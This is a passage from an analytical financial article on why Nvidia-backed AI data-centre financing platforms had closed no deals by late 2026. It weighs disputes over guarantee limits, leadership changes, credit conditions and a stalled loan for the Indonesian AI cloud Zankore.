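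According to the same summary, the key obstacle was how to divide the risk. Nvidia would support at most 25% of a project's cost, while Wall Street investors wanted it to support more. "Project's cost" is more specific than Nvidia's own word, "opportunity", but it comes from a summary of a newspaper article and may simplify the memorandums' terms.

Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported the same dispute about seven weeks apart. They may have spoken to some of the same people, so the second report may not independently confirm the first. But it suggests that any improvement in the terms during October had not been enough to complete a deal.

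Nvidia's public statements support only part of this account. The company warned in August that the arrangements might never lead to final agreements, and it told Reuters that financing structures would vary. Press reports, not Nvidia, are the source for the dispute over the 25% limit and the expected date of the first deal.

The lack of deals is less surprising if most of the work began after August, because a lender who accepted Nvidia's terms would still have to choose a customer, agree a lease, check the data centre and draft the loan contracts. But the executives claimed that many suitable deals were already in preparation. If so, either those deals needed more changes than the executives had suggested, or the parties could not agree on Nvidia's contribution.

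### What Kress told investors

When Nvidia reported its results on 17 November, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told analysts that it was taking "a very strong look" at the types of companies it wanted to help with financing, according to Technopolis News. 金融界 reported her remarks more broadly, saying that Nvidia was strictly assessing future investments, commitments and guarantees and would be more careful about such deals.

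Kress also said that Nvidia was not changing its policy, according to Technopolis News. Nvidia had always been free to decide project by project whether to support a platform deal, so it could become more selective without changing any agreement. Her remarks did not rule out support for the platforms, but they made it less likely that Nvidia would give lenders a larger guarantee for a customer it considered weak.

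Kress had resisted Huang's increasingly ambitious deals and was behind the cut in the planned guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, according to press reports that Technopolis News cited. If those reports are right, she took charge just as lenders were asking for more of the support she had tried to limit.

Nvidia was not short of money. It reported that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to 25 October and still had board approval to buy back another $227.3 billion of shares. By comparison, supporting 47% of $500 billion of projects would expose it to at most $235 billion. However, Nvidia can stop buybacks in a bad year, but it would have to honour a guarantee when its customers were failing.

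Nvidia also had little immediate need for the extra sales. At the November results, management raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, from about 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Its fourth-quarter sales forecast also beat Wall Street's expectations (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

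Kress had said in August that supply was limiting growth. As long as that remains true, a guarantee that helps one customer buy chips may only divert them from another customer who could have paid without help. Nvidia would then take on more risk for few additional sales.

The case for guarantees is stronger over the long term. Kerravala reported that Kress said Nvidia's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade, so the company needs customers who can keep buying after the shortage ends. An AI lab that finances a rival's chips in 2027 may also design its software around them. Nvidia could therefore lose later sales by being too cautious about guarantees, even if it sells everything it makes during the shortage.

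### Huang's departure and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president and chief executive. Pitcher and colleagues described him as ousted and reported that investors had become more sceptical that the plan would reach its target without him. They did not say how many investors thought this.

Investors had reason to be concerned, because Huang had been the driving force behind the plan. A signed guarantee binds Nvidia whoever runs the company, but the memorandums reportedly left each decision on support for later. Until a contract is signed, lenders have to consider whether a new chief executive will want the deal.

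At first the change seemed permanent. Huang had just said publicly that he was willing to return, but Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him. Kerravala concluded from the earnings call that Nvidia could operate well without its founder but had yet to show who would decide its long-term direction.

Huang's return, reported by CNA, removed the specific reason for doubt that The Wall Street Journal had described, but it did not settle the dispute over guarantees, which Reuters had reported six weeks before he left. His absence could have made an agreement harder to reach in the second half of November, but it can't explain why there was no deal in September or October.

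### How far credit conditions explain the delay

金融界 reported that lenders had grown more cautious about whether AI companies could repay their debts and had begun to tighten their terms. No other report links the wider credit market to the platforms as directly. Stricter lenders would ask Nvidia for more support, so the two explanations partly overlap.

Lenders were still funding AI. Broadcom's $63 billion deal for Anthropic in October and the heavy sales of AI-related debt in November show that money was available for borrowers with strong credit and for deals in which the chip supplier took more of the risk. A small AI cloud might not have been able to borrow on the same terms, but a general shortage of money is not enough to explain why none of the six platforms had closed a deal.

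Shares in AI companies fell that autumn, and Nvidia's fell especially far. *Kevin O'Leary Says "The Bank Of Nvidia Is Closed"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that they closed at $125.53 on 20 November, down 23% in a week and 43% in a month. These figures imply that the shares had already lost about a quarter of their value before that week, so part of the fall came before the November results, although some of it may have followed Huang's resignation on 12 November.

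Lower share prices can leave an AI lab with less money for rent, because it can no longer sell shares at a high price. That makes the lab a riskier tenant, but it may also need to borrow more, which would increase demand for the platforms. Nvidia would pay a guarantee from its cash and profits, so the fall in share prices did not directly reduce its ability to pay. Its free cash flow was $44 billion in the latest quarter, according to Tiarsmith.

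Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, went further, writing on 21 November that "the bank of NVIDIA is closed" and arguing that companies could no longer finance new data centres on Nvidia's balance sheet. He expected investigations to keep the company under scrutiny for some time. Tiarsmith also cites a Reuters report that enforcement staff at the US securities regulator were looking into Nvidia's accounting practices. Although an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, lenders who rely on a guarantee want to be confident in the guarantor's accounts.

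O'Leary's argument applies only partly to the platforms, since outside investors would supply their cash. But Nvidia's unwillingness to offer support would still hurt the platforms, because lenders were asking Nvidia for more support.

In late November the Bank of England warned about the growth of AI borrowing and the refinancing costs of weaker borrowers, according to EconoTimes. The warning came too late to explain the delay that The Wall Street Journal had reported on 18 November, but it could make some lenders more cautious in later negotiations.

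### Another Nvidia-backed loan that stalled

Banks were also struggling with a smaller loan outside the six platforms. Zankore, an AI cloud that launched in Indonesia in August with backing from Nvidia and others, wanted to borrow $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips. Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank underwrote the loan, committing to provide the money and planning to sell parts of the debt to other lenders. They had hoped to finish by the end of October but still had not in December, according to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg article.

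On paper, the lenders had considerable protection. Nvidia was to buy any computing capacity that Zankore could not sell, up to 100 megawatts, for six years. This commitment would cover the whole first stage of the project and last a year longer than the loan. The interest rate was 3.3 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for dollar loans. If Zankore borrowed the full amount, that margin would earn the lenders about $102 million a year.

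Faisal gives three reasons for the delay. Nvidia had not signed the purchase contract, and its final terms did not yet satisfy the lenders. Zankore had not approved the financial model that the lenders needed for their own decisions. Since 19 November, companies have also needed a US licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, so the lead banks wanted clearance from the US government before they resumed work. The banks had already missed their October target when this rule took effect, so only the first two of these reasons can explain the original delay.

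The unsigned contract is the closest parallel to the platforms. That deal had a named customer, an agreed interest rate and five committed banks, but other lenders would not join with only a general promise from Nvidia. They wanted to know exactly when Nvidia would pay. The platforms' memorandums gave lenders even less to examine.

Zankore is a new company in a country that the export rule affects, so a large American AI lab may not face the same problems. The loan was late, but Faisal reported no default or cancellation.

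According to Faisal, the rating agency S&P has said it may lower Nvidia's AA rating because of concerns about management and governance. A cut of one or two notches would still leave Nvidia well above BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, so lenders would probably still accept its guarantee, but they might charge slightly more for loans that depend on it.
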